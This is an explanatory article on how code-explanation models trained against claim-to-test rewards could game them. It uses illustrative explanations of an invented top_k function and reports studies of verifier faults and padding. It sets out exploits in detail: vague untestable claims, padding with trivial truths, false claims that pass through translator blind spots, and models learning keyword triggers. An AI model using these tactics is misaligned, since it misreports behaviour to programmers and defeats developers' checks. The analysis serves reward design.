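# How code-explanation models game rewards that turn their claims into tests

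## How a claim-to-test reward scores an explanation

A code explanation describes in prose what a program does, including what it returns, what it changes and how it behaves on unusual inputs. Language models write these explanations as comments, documentation and answers to programmers' questions. Developers can train a model to write better explanations through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number (the reward), and an update to the model makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method needs a procedure that can score an explanation without a person reading it.

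The older procedure compares the explanation with a reference text. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. The systems it discusses for describing code based their reward on BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. This overlap is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. For example, "Returns the scores in descending order" and "returns the scores in ascending order" differ by only one word, but one of them is wrong for any given sorting function.

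A claim-to-test reward scores an explanation by running tests instead of comparing it with a reference. A chain of programs splits the explanation into single statements, turns each statement into a small test, runs the tests on the code, and rewards the model for the tests that pass. Running a test takes little compute, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on the wording of a reference. But the score measures only part of what makes an explanation good, and a model can raise its score during training while neglecting the rest.

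### From prose to a number

The following function is an illustration invented for this purpose, as are all the explanations of it below.

```python
def top_k(scores, k):
    scores.sort(reverse=True)
    return scores[:k]
```

The function sorts a list of scores from largest to smallest and returns the first k entries. It sorts in place, so the call reorders the caller's own list. A good explanation would mention this, because if a programmer keeps a second list of names matched to the scores by position, the names will no longer match after the call.

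The *explainer*, the model under training, receives the code and writes some sentences about it. The *checker*, the whole scoring pipeline, carries out every step after that.

The checker begins with a *decomposer*, usually a language model, which splits the prose into *atomic claims*. An atomic claim is one piece of information that a judge can call true or false by itself. The sentence "it returns the largest scores in descending order" contains two atomic claims, that the result holds the largest scores and that it is in descending order. If a function returned the largest scores in their original order, only the first claim would be true.

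A *translator*, usually also a language model, then turns each atomic claim into an executable test. From the claim that k = 0 raises a ValueError (a standard Python error type), it might write a test that calls top_k([3, 1, 2], 0) and passes only if that error occurs. The translator's designer has to decide what input to give it. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, built a tool that writes tests from the comments on Java methods. They gave their test-writing model the comment and the method's signature but withheld the body, because they reasoned that the code might otherwise influence the tests more than the comment does.

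The test runner executes each test on the real code. In the ValueError case, the function returns an empty list instead of raising an error, so the test fails. If the test matches the claim, one failure refutes the claim, whereas a pass shows only that the claim held on the inputs tried. The test runs exactly as written, but a language model wrote it from the English claim and may have misinterpreted that claim.

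Finally, a rule combines the results. The simplest rule is the *precision reward*, S/T, where T is the number of claims checked and S is the number that pass. Claims that the translator cannot turn into tests count toward neither S nor T.

### Where the fraction comes from

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced this fraction in *FActScore*, before it was used on code, to measure how much of a long model-written text is true. They asked language models for biographies, broke each biography into atomic facts, and computed the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports. They scored facts rather than sentences because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did at the time. Its sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average. When human annotators checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI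 71.5%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, call this general scheme decompose-then-verify. A claim-to-test reward follows the same scheme but checks each claim by running a test instead of consulting Wikipedia.

Two properties of the original score matter once somebody trains a model on it. Every fact has the same weight, so a person's nationality counts for as much as the achievement that made the person famous. The score also measures precision without recall, so it depends on whether the stated facts are true but not on whether the important facts are included. Min and colleagues warned that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer, and they printed a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that never mentions how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They advised publishing the score together with the rate of refusals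 and the average number of facts. A person comparing models can read all three numbers, but a training algorithm usually optimizes one, and the other two have no effect unless the designers build them into that number.

The annotators in that study could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the request and exclude it from the count, which S/T on tests doesn't allow. They did so for 8 to 15% of the cases, depending on the model.

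A score that is accurate on average can still make a poor reward. Min and colleagues automated their score and came within 2 percentage points of the human figure for a model's overall precision, but they noted that the automatic judge was imperfect on individual facts. When they used ChatGPT as the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. Such errors can cancel out when an evaluator averages over thousands of biographies. Reinforcement learning rewards each output separately, however, which suggests that it would favor the outputs the judge scores too high.

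### What training does with the number

In reinforcement-learning terms the explainer is the policy, the thing whose behavior the training adjusts. A common algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for which *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives a compact account. For one task, the model samples a group of K answers. Each answer i receives a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

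A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the mean reward in the group, σ the standard deviation, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An answer's reward therefore matters mainly relative to the other rewards in its group. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group provides no learning signal and the algorithm skips it.

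*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which nobody can compute directly, from the proxy that stands in for it during training. The two tend to rise together early on, but strong optimization moves the model toward unusual outputs where the proxy no longer tracks the true objective. They add that a proxy compresses many qualities into one number, so it gives the same score to outputs of very different worth. They count tests and other programmatic verifiers among such proxies because these checks are objective but narrow.

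### Four explanations of one function

Explanation A of top_k makes six claims:

1. The result is in descending order.
2. For non-negative k, its length is the smaller of k and the length of the list.
3. It holds the largest elements.
4. After the call, the input list itself is in descending order.
5. A negative k drops the |k| smallest elements.
6. Calling the function with k = 0 raises a ValueError.

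The first five claims are true. The last is false, since the call returns an empty list. With faithful tests, A passes five of six and scores 0.83. It is still useful despite the error, because a programmer who reads it learns about the reordered input and the odd behavior for negative k, both of which cause bugs.

Explanation B states that the function "makes an appropriate selection" and that it "returns a list". The checker can't turn "appropriate" into a test, so it drops the first statement. The second statement passes its test, so B scores 1/1.

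Explanation C repeats all of A and adds 14 trivial truths, such as that the function has two parameters, that its name is top_k, and that it accepts a list of numbers. Nineteen of its 20 claims pass, for a score of 0.95, even though it still includes A's claim about the ValueError.

Explanation D keeps only the first three claims of A and adds a false one, that the function leaves the input list unchanged. A faithful test would copy the list, call the function, and compare the list with the copy. Suppose the translator instead writes a test that calls the function twice on the same list and compares the two return values. The values agree because sorting a sorted list changes nothing, so the test passes. D scores 4/4 even though it misinforms the reader on the point where a mistake is most likely to do damage.

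The table treats the four as a single GRPO group, with a mean reward of 0.946 and a standard deviation of 0.068.

| Explanation | Passed (S) | Checked (T) | Reward S/T | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five informative truths, one error | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | −1.65 |
| B: one vague statement, one trivial truth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
| C: A plus 14 trivial truths | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | +0.06 |
| D: three truths, one harmful falsehood | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.80 |

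C is arguably as informative as A, but the same facts are buried in padding. A is by far the most informative of the concise explanations, yet it is the only one of the four that this update makes less likely. The texts and figures are illustrative and don't come from a model or an experiment. They show what the formula does with such explanations, but not how often a real explainer would produce them.

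The reward does push A in a sensible direction. Deleting the false sentence raises A's score to 5/5, so an explainer that learned to drop its errors and keep everything else would do very well. But the corrected A would only tie with B and D, so which one the explainer learns to write depends on how reliably it can produce each. If it gets 90% of its informative claims right, it averages 0.90 when it writes them and 1.00 when it writes "returns a list".

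Adding a claim that has probability p of passing changes the expected reward from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is an increase only if p is greater than S/T, the explanation's current score. At a score of 0.95, a remark about negative k that the explainer would get right four times in five lowers the expected reward, even if a reader would want it. At a perfect score, any claim that might fail lowers it.

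### The three exploits

B is an example of *vagueness*. The explainer fills its prose with *untranslatable claims*, which the translator can't turn into tests. These claims don't lower the score because they are never counted, and one safe claim is enough to keep T above zero. The exploit depends on how the reward treats missing tests, and existing tools that test comments treat them leniently. Kang and colleagues ignored tests that did not compile. *CASCADE* (2026), which detects mismatches between code and documentation, reports no inconsistency if its tests still fail to compile after three repair attempts. This is reasonable for a detector, which should raise an alarm only when it has evidence. In a reward, the same rule lets the explainer avoid failed tests by writing untestable claims.

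C exemplifies *padding*, the use of *filler claims*, which are true but trivial, repeated or irrelevant to what the reader asked. Each one reduces the effect of errors on the score. Adding 14 filler claims to A raises its score to 0.95, and adding 94 raises it to 0.99, but no number of them can raise it to 1.00 while the error remains. If an explanation has no failures, S/T is already 1 and filler doesn't change it. The arithmetic therefore suggests that padding raises the score most for an explainer that still makes many mistakes, and hardly at all for one that now makes only a few safe claims. Nobody seems to have checked this prediction for code explanations.

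D is an example of using a *blind spot*, a kind of claim for which the translator regularly writes a test that passes although the claim is false. This regularity makes a blind spot worth exploiting. If the translator got one test in fifty wrong at random, the resulting noise would average out over a long training run. But if it nearly always checks return values when the claim concerns side effects, the model consistently earns reward for one particular kind of false claim.

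None of the three requires the explainer to understand the checker or intend anything. A vague, padded or wrongly confirmed explanation only has to appear occasionally among the samples and score above its group's average, and the update then makes similar explanations more likely. This may also be hard to reverse. Once every sampled explanation of a function looks like B, they all score 1.00, so the group provides no training signal and GRPO skips it.

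### What evidence exists

No published training run of exactly this pipeline has turned up. Masud and colleagues survey papers up to December 2025, though they warn that they may have missed very recent manuscripts. In their survey, the rewards for describing code measure textual similarity, and they recommend continuing to use it for such tasks. A company could also have trained an explainer this way without publishing anything. For now, any conclusions about code explainers come from related settings, which have different parts of the pipeline.

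Tools that write tests from comments have both the translator and the runner, and they work on real code, but they are used as detectors and not to train an explainer. They can show where translation goes wrong, but not how a model would adapt to the errors.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the precision of atomic claims as a reward in reinforcement learning, and reports that optimizing it alone made the model's answers much shorter and less detailed. This is a measured case of a policy adapting to S/T, but the verifier was a language model with web search, and the answers concerned general knowledge rather than code.

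Reinforcement learning on formal specifications is closely related to claim-to-test rewards. A specification is a precise description of a program's behavior. It is *sound* if it allows everything the program does, much as an explanation can be true, and *complete* if it allows nothing else, much as an explanation can be informative. *Re:Form* (2025) trains a model to write specifications for existing code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model earns reward for specifications that compile, that the verifier confirms, and that are at least as precise as a reference. *SpecRL* (2026) adds a separate reward for precision, because a weak specification and a strong one can both pass the verifier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model writes programs to meet given specifications. Some of these specifications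 were so weak that a program returning a constant satisfied them, so the model earned the reward without writing the intended algorithm. These results are measured, but they concern formal text, with no English to decompose. They are therefore relevant to empty claims and weak conditions, but hardly at all to vague prose.

Rubric-based training also computes its reward as a fraction. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes it, a developer lists criteria for each prompt, a language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies. The denominator is fixed in advance, whereas in a claim-to-test reward the explainer sets its own denominator by choosing what to claim, which B and C exploit. Even with a fixed list, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rubric scores rose while factual correctness, conciseness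 and relevance declined.

*ExecVerify* (2026) perhaps comes closest to a claim-to-test reward for code without being one. Its training procedure runs a program, records which statements execute and what values the variables take, and generates questions from the record. The model earns reward for correct predictions, which are checked against the record without a translator. Because the training procedure chooses the questions, the model can't pick safe ones. But this trains the model to predict execution, and doesn't establish whether it would choose the right things to tell a reader.

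*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about the translator's error rate. The researchers trained models on a task close to the translator's, turning written programming problems into conditions that a computer can evaluate. They also built a machine-generated dataset in which every problem had to pass fixed test cases and a panel of language-model judges, whose tasks included rejecting conditions that merely restate a solution. Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21. In nine of those, the declarative and executable versions of the condition shared the same misunderstanding of the text, so proving that they agreed could not have exposed it. Seven percent is a modest error rate, but nobody was trying to exploit the dataset. An explainer trained on the reward would write more of whatever kind of false claim had passed before,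 so the share of false claims that pass could rise well above the rate a reviewer measures before training.

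## Tests written from code comments: document testing and CASCADE

Document testing and CASCADE both write tests from documentation, and they have most of the parts of a claim-to-test checker. Their developers built them to warn people about bad documentation, so the measurements below come from documentation that nobody wrote to fool a checker. Any claim about how training would affect such a checker is inference.

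The idea of testing code against its comments is older than language models. *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) used simple word rules to infer from Java comments how a method should handle null (Java's marker for a missing value). Its random tests exposed 29 real inconsistencies between comments and code, along with 39 false alarms.

### Document testing

Kang and colleagues first measured how often model-written comments are false. They took 180 public methods from open-source Java projects, had three language models write a comment for each, and compared the 540 comments by hand with the code and the original human comments. They counted a comment as inaccurate if it contained any false statement. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's were inaccurate. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

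The researchers tested nine existing techniques for finding these errors on 141 GPT-3.5 comments that they could label as accurate or inaccurate without doubt. The techniques included detectors built to spot mismatches between code and comments, direct questions to a language model, and text-similarity measures such as BLEU. None gave significantly different outputs for accurate and inaccurate comments, and the lowest p-value in either of two statistical tests was 0.156.

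Document testing works in two steps. GPT-3.5 first lists the testable properties in a comment, each in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that". It then writes three tests for each property, using the class name, the constructors and some existing tests as guidance. In one successful case, a comment described a table lookup as returning null for an unknown column. The method raises an exception instead, so the test for that property failed and showed which statement was false.

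To combine the results, suppose that a test written from an accurate comment passes with probability p₁, and a test written from an inaccurate comment with a lower probability p₂. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Taking logarithms and rescaling gives a score of

n_pass − w · n_fail, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂)

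For example, if p₁ were 0.8 and p₂ were 0.6, w would be about 2.4. In the experiments, the score worked best with w above 10, meaning one failure outweighed ten passes. Kang and colleagues think this is because a single false statement makes a comment inaccurate, however many of its other statements pass.

This score penalizes errors much more heavily than the precision reward S/T. With w = 100 and one test per claim, the padded explanation C of top_k gets 19 − 100 = −81, compared with 0.95 under S/T, so filler no longer offsets its error. The score also separates the nearly empty B from A without its false sentence, which tie under S/T but here get 1 and 5. But adding the 14 filler claims to the corrected A raises its score from 5 to 19, so using this score as a reward would directly encourage padding.

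Tests written from accurate comments passed significantly more often than those from inaccurate ones (p = 0.002), but test results are a weak guide to whether any single comment is accurate. Some inaccurate comments contained errors that running code can't reveal, because they misstated what the developer intended or referred to methods that don't exist. For the rest of the analysis, the researchers set these aside and kept only the inaccurate comments that misdescribed behavior. The score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67, which is roughly the chance that a random accurate comment scores higher than a random inaccurate one (guessing gives 0.5). Rejecting every comment below a normalized score of 0.8 removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. In a batch where a third of the comments are inaccurate, that filter would lower the share only to about 27%.

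The misleading results had several causes. One accurate comment described a method that takes a URL, and nearly all its tests failed because they tried to build the URL from a file that didn't exist. Another comment only marked a method as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it, and GPT-3.5 made up the property that calling the method has no effect. An inaccurate comment, meanwhile, can pass many tests because most of it is true.

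### CASCADE's second implementation

A failed test doesn't show whether the documentation or the test is wrong. To address this, *CASCADE* (2026) removes the method's original body, has a language model write a new one from the documentation, and runs the same tests on both versions.

The method startsWithAny, from a widely used Java library, checks whether a text starts with any of several prefixes. Its documentation wrongly described it as case-insensitive. A test that expects "HELLO World!" to match "hell" fails on the real method and passes on the fresh implementation, so CASCADE reports an inconsistency. If the translator had instead misread the documentation and written a test requiring the text to start with all the prefixes, that test would fail on both versions, and CASCADE would ignore it. If any test passes on the real code but fails on the fresh implementation, CASCADE concludes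 that the fresh implementation is faulty and reports nothing for that method, even if other tests indicate an inconsistency.

For the benchmark, the researchers read 4,474 commits in open-source Java projects to find changes that corrected a false statement in the documentation. They could still compile and run 71 of the methods they found, and these became the inconsistent cases. The 814 consistent cases are the corrected versions of those 71 plus 743 other methods from the same classes.

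On the 71 inconsistent cases and their 71 corrections, counting every failed test as an inconsistency gave 41 true reports and 27 false ones, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.59. The full procedure gave 15 true reports and 2 false ones, which raised precision to 0.88 but cut recall to 0.21. Questioning the same language model directly gave a precision between 0.53 and 0.59, hardly better than reporting at random. In a sample where nine methods in ten had correct documentation, which is closer to a real project, CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39 but was still the highest of all the methods compared.

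The researchers also ran versions of the tool on current Java, C# and Rust projects. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies to the maintainers, and 10 have since been fixed. In one case the documentation was right and the code was wrong. A random-number method in Bogus, a C# library for generating test data, crashed when the caller asked for numbers near the top of its range. Across the nine projects with published counts, the tool found 30 confirmed inconsistencies, 17 of them too minor to report, and raised 44 false alarms. Most of these runs used an older and weaker model than the benchmark runs.

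### How translation goes wrong

The errors in these tools suggest four ways a test can fail to match its claim. The effects on S/T in the table are derived from the formula, not measured.

| Error in the test | Example | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected value | The made-up rule that a deprecated method does nothing | Usually fails and lowers the reward | Passes if the wrong value happens to match the code |
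| Broken setup | The URL built from a missing file | Usually fails and lowers the reward | May pass if the claim predicts an error |
| Does not compile | A call to a function that doesn't exist | Drops out, which costs a little if another claim fails | Drops out, so the penalty disappears |
| Misses the property | The repeated call in explanation D of top_k | No effect | Passes and raises the reward |

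Explanation A makes five true claims and one false one, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. Its score rises to 5/5 if the test for the false claim doesn't compile, but falls only to 4/5, or 0.80, if the test for a true claim doesn't. If every test is equally likely to fail to compile, A's expected score stays at 5/6. The explainer gains on average only if tests for its false claims fail to compile more often than tests for its true ones.

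*CASCADE* provides some evidence of how often true claims fail their tests. It generated an average of 8.4 tests per method, and about two of them failed on both the real code and the fresh implementation. The researchers attribute most of these failures to bad tests. A claim-to-test reward has no fresh implementation to compare with, so it would count each one as a failed claim. *CASCADE* only makes the comparison for methods with at least one failed test, so the share across all methods may be lower. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites an audit that found a similar problem. In that audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

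Errors that let false claims pass are harder to count, because a pass on an irrelevant test looks like any other pass. In the best available figure, about four in ten of CASCADE's inconsistent cases produced no failed test. The researchers attribute this mostly to tests that didn't compile and to missing test cases that would have exposed the difference. The rate is per piece of documentation, not per claim, and they don't report which kinds of claim slipped through most often, though that would be more useful for designing a reward.

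### Random errors and regular errors

When a filter becomes a reward, it matters whether the explainer can influence when the checker errs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A blind spot is a systematic error in which the checker accepts false claims.

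Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a checker rewards a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Training can still improve the model as long as J is above zero. The values of J below come from the published rates, assuming a developer rewarded every comment that the filter lets through.

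| Filter | Accurate comments rewarded | Inaccurate comments rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document testing, cutoff at 0.8 | 72% | 54% | 0.18 |
| CASCADE, any failed test counts | 63% | 41% | 0.22 |
| CASCADE, full procedure | 97% | 79% | 0.18 |

The datasets differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the second implementation, which greatly improves CASCADE's precision, doesn't improve J at all. It protects nearly all accurate documentation from false alarms, but it also lets through most of the inaccurate documentation that the tests had caught. That trade would suit a person who has to investigate every alarm, but it doesn't improve a reward. It may even make the reward worse, because one of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that, at the same J, wrongly rewarded answers hurt training more than wrongly rejected ones.

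Random errors do not always average out. Gupta and Joshi conclude that they mostly slow learning, but can lower the final result if the training budget is fixed. In one study, flipping 10% of individual rewards at random lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4.

Systematic verifier errors can do far more damage than random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using deliberately faulty verifiers. Random faults delayed training, but the models mostly ended up performing about as well as they would have with an accurate verifier. One model reached 85.6% accuracy with an accurate verifier, but stalled at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".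 In the "python" run, it learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number.

The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. The researchers then cut that range in half, so that only errors on one side of the correct answer passed. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but the model ended up worse. The outcome for the keyword faults depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether outputs with the trigger tended to be better or worse than average. Rare triggers that went with bad answers usually disappeared.

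Models also learn to avoid systematic rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. Such avoidance could do more harm in an explainer. If tests that involve files usually break during setup, true claims about files will usually fail however they are worded, and the explainer would probably learn to leave them out. This is an inference from the arithmetic experiments. If it holds, a checker whose only errors are rejections of true claims could still narrow what explanations cover.

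Models don't exploit every systematic error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned to write programs by training against incomplete unit tests that accepted some wrong solutions. The training reward was inflated, but accuracy on held-out problems didn't suffer, and the wrongly accepted solutions did not become more common over 800 steps. A plausible reason is that each gap was specific to one problem's tests, so a wrong program that passed them was of no use on the next problem. A translator, however, handles claims about every function in the training set. If it regularly mishandles claims about side effects, the same kind of false claim earns reward throughout the training set, so the error is more like the keyword than the incomplete tests.

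The word rules in *@tComment* show that a translator can look accurate and still be exploitable. If a parameter's description contains a negation within three words of "null", the tool expects the method to raise an exception when it receives null. Otherwise it expects normal behavior. The tool therefore misreads "if non-null" as a ban on null. It would also misread an invented sentence such as "null is a value this method will never accept", because "never" is more than three words from "null". If the method does accept null, that sentence is false but its test passes. Tan and colleagues still found the rules 97 to 100% accurate on sampled comments, largely because developers describe null in a few standard phrases. A model under training could move away from those phrases if others score better.

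A language model has no fixed rule of this kind, so its blind spots are probably less consistent. That could matter a great deal, because in the arithmetic experiments the trained model did not exploit a false acceptance that occurred only half the time. Before using current language models in a reward, one would mainly need to measure how consistently they mistranslate particular kinds of claim.

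### Vague documentation and the second implementation

CASCADE's fresh implementation could also protect vague documentation. Suppose an explanation of top_k reads only "selects scores appropriately and returns a list". The translator also receives the function's name and parameters, so it may well write a test that expects the k largest scores in descending order. The real code passes, and the explanation gets credit for information that came from the function's name.

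Now suppose the translator writes a test that assumes the function leaves the caller's list unchanged, as many functions do, though the explanation doesn't say so. The test fails on the real code, which reorders the list. If the fresh implementation sorts a copy of the list, the test passes there and CASCADE reports an inconsistency. If it sorts the list in place, the test fails on both versions and CASCADE drops it. If the explanation had explicitly claimed that the list stays unchanged, the test would usually expose the false claim, because a fresh implementation written from that explanation would probably leave the list unchanged.

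The protection is only partial, since a language model writes both the tests and the fresh implementation and often makes the same assumption in both. The two false alarms on the balanced benchmark came from such shared assumptions about details that the documentation left open. One of the useful finds arose the same way. A method called set_value in RustQuant, a Rust library for finance, returns the difference between the old and the new value. Its documentation didn't mention this, and the tests checked for the new value, as a programmer would expect. Leaving out a detail is therefore risky when a function does something unusual, which is also when a reader most needs the information. Vague documentation carries no such risk when a function behaves as its name suggests.

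The veto creates a less obvious way to game CASCADE, because a vague sentence can protect a false one elsewhere in the same explanation. Suppose an explanation falsely claims that top_k raises a ValueError for k = 0 and adds that it "handles a negative k in the usual way". The test for the ValueError fails on the real code and passes on the fresh implementation, which would normally lead to a report. But the translator might write a test for "the usual way" that expects Python's usual slicing, which the real code follows, while the fresh implementation returns an empty list. That test passes on the real code and fails on the fresh implementation, so CASCADE discards the whole report, including the valid evidence about the ValueError. On the balanced benchmark, the veto removed one of three false reports and two of seventeen true ones. The developers who wrote that documentation had no incentive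 to trigger the veto, but an explainer rewarded by CASCADE would.

Explanation D makes a false claim about side effects that passes because the test was badly chosen. Neither the fresh implementation nor the veto can fix this. CASCADE writes a fresh implementation only after a test has failed, so both steps can dismiss a suspected error in the documentation but can't find one that the test missed. Catching D would require a better translator from claims to tests.

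## Obvious and repeated claims: the Core filter

Padding works even when the checker makes no mistakes, because a filler claim is true and a faithful test of it passes. A better translator therefore wouldn't help. Jiang and colleagues measured how far padding can raise a claim-based score and built a filter, Core, that decides which claims to count. Their figures come from biographies and other factual prose, so everything below about code explanations is inference.

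### Inflating the score

The simplest attack only changes the prompt. An ordinary request for a biography of the footballer Adil Rami produced a text with a factual precision (S/T) of 81.5%. A request to say something tautological about him and repeat it in different words produced a text that scored 100%, with claims that he is a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league.

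Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, and merged the result into fluent text. The average FActScore fell from 54.0% for the original biographies to 47.7%. Adding six obvious sentences to the end of each corrupted text raised the average to 54.2%, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%, above the original score. Adding ten repetitive sentences instead raised it to 56.2%. Texts on culture and entertainment originally scored 81.5%, and their corrupted versions needed between 40 and 50 extra sentences to return to that score.

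The researchers then trained models to write filler. They wrote two sample texts for each of five people, one made of obvious facts and one that repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. Prompted with these samples, Mistral generated five more texts in each style for each of 1,024 people, whom the researchers divided into training, development and test sets. They fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to produce such texts when given the ordinary biography prompt. Mistral's FActScore was 83.0% after training on obvious facts and 78.0% after training on repetition, compared with 54.0% without this training. GPT-2 reached 82.2% with obvious facts but only 35.4% with repetition, probably because a model must know at least one fact about a person to repeat it.

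In the abstract of their first version, from July 2024, Jiang and colleagues wrote that training can produce high scores in this way. They cut that sentence from the published abstract but kept the experiment and its biography results in the paper. The training was supervised, meaning the models imitated filler that the researchers had chosen. The experiment shows that even a weak model can learn the style and that using it raises the score. It doesn't show whether a model starts padding by itself during reinforcement learning, a question to which Meta's factuality reward is relevant.

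### How the filter selects claims

Core works between the decomposer and the verification step, so it selects claims without knowing which are true. It relies on entailment, the relation in which the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another. "Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot". A small language model trained to recognize entailment makes two kinds of comparison:

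1. It compares each claim with the sentence it came from. If the sentence doesn't entail the claim, the decomposer has probably distorted the text.
2. It compares every pair of claims. If either claim entails the other, Core treats them as a repetition and counts at most one. This covers paraphrases, which entail each other, and weaker versions of a claim, like the second sentence about Collins.

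To measure informativeness, Core needs a list H of statements that hold for nearly everything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including "{name} is a person", "{name} breathes" and "{name} is famous". Another model estimates P(c | h), the probability that claim c is true given a statement h from the list. The weight of the claim is

w(c) = min over h in H of [−log P(c | h)] − ε

A claim with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of about 3, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets almost nothing. The small constant ε pushes the weights of the most obvious claims below zero. A second classifier is meant to exclude any claim that a statement in H entails. The appendix prints this rule with its condition reversed, so the main text is the version to follow when reimplementing it. Core can also set the weight to zero if the sentence is irrelevant to the request.

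The last step is an optimization. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core counts claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Core chooses the values that

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse, and Σ aᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

Here aᵢ is q − 1 if the source sentence entails claim i, and q if it doesn't. The second constraint requires at least a share q of the selected claims to be faithful to the text. The checker then verifies the selected claims and computes S/T as usual.

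Suppose an explanation of top_k makes the five claims below, and H contains "{name} is a function". The probabilities are invented, and ε is 0.05.

| Claim | True? | P(c given H) | Weight | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The result is in descending order | Yes | 0.10 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 2. The returned scores run from highest to lowest | Yes | 0.12 | 2.07 | No, repeats claim 1 |
| 3. top_k is a function | Yes | 0.99 | −0.04 | No, obvious |
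| 4. The call reorders the input list | Yes | 0.05 | 2.95 | Yes |
| 5. k = 0 raises a ValueError | No | 0.08 | 2.48 | Yes |

Without the filter, four of five claims pass, so the score is 0.80. Core selects claims 1, 4 and 5, for a total weight of about 7.7. Replacing claim 1 with claim 2 would lower the total to 7.5, and adding claim 3 would also lower it slightly. Two of the three selected claims pass, so the filtered score is 0.67. Ten more paraphrases of claim 1 would raise the unfiltered score to 14/15, or 0.93, but leave the filtered score at 0.67.

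Core uses its weights only to select claims. The selected claims all count equally, so leaving out doubtful ones like claim 5 still raises the score. Core also doesn't specify a score for an explanation with no selected claims. A reward would have to give it zero, because otherwise an explanation made entirely of filler might go unpenalized.

### Scores under attack

The table gives Mistral's scores in percent, before and after filtering. SAFE checks claims against web search results, and VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

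| Metric and subject | Ordinary text | Obvious claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| FActScore with finer splitting, biographies | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 |
| SAFE, biographies | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| FActScore, culture | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| FActScore, geography | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
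| SAFE, medicine | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |
| VeriScore, geography | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 |

With the filter, ordinary text scores higher than filler in every row. The score for GPT-2's obvious biographies falls from 82.2% to 0.7%. In the mixing experiment, the filtered score of the corrupted biographies stays between 41% and 43% no matter how many sentences the researchers add.

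Without the filter, padding with obvious claims helped most where ordinary text had many errors, as simple averaging predicts. It raised FActScore by 29 points on biographies, where errors were common, but by only 7 on culture and almost nothing on medicine. It lowered VeriScore by 11 points, perhaps because VeriScore's decomposer already ignores many empty statements. A claim-to-test checker that drops claims it can't turn into tests might get some of the same protection, but not against trivial claims that are easy to test, such as how many parameters a function has.

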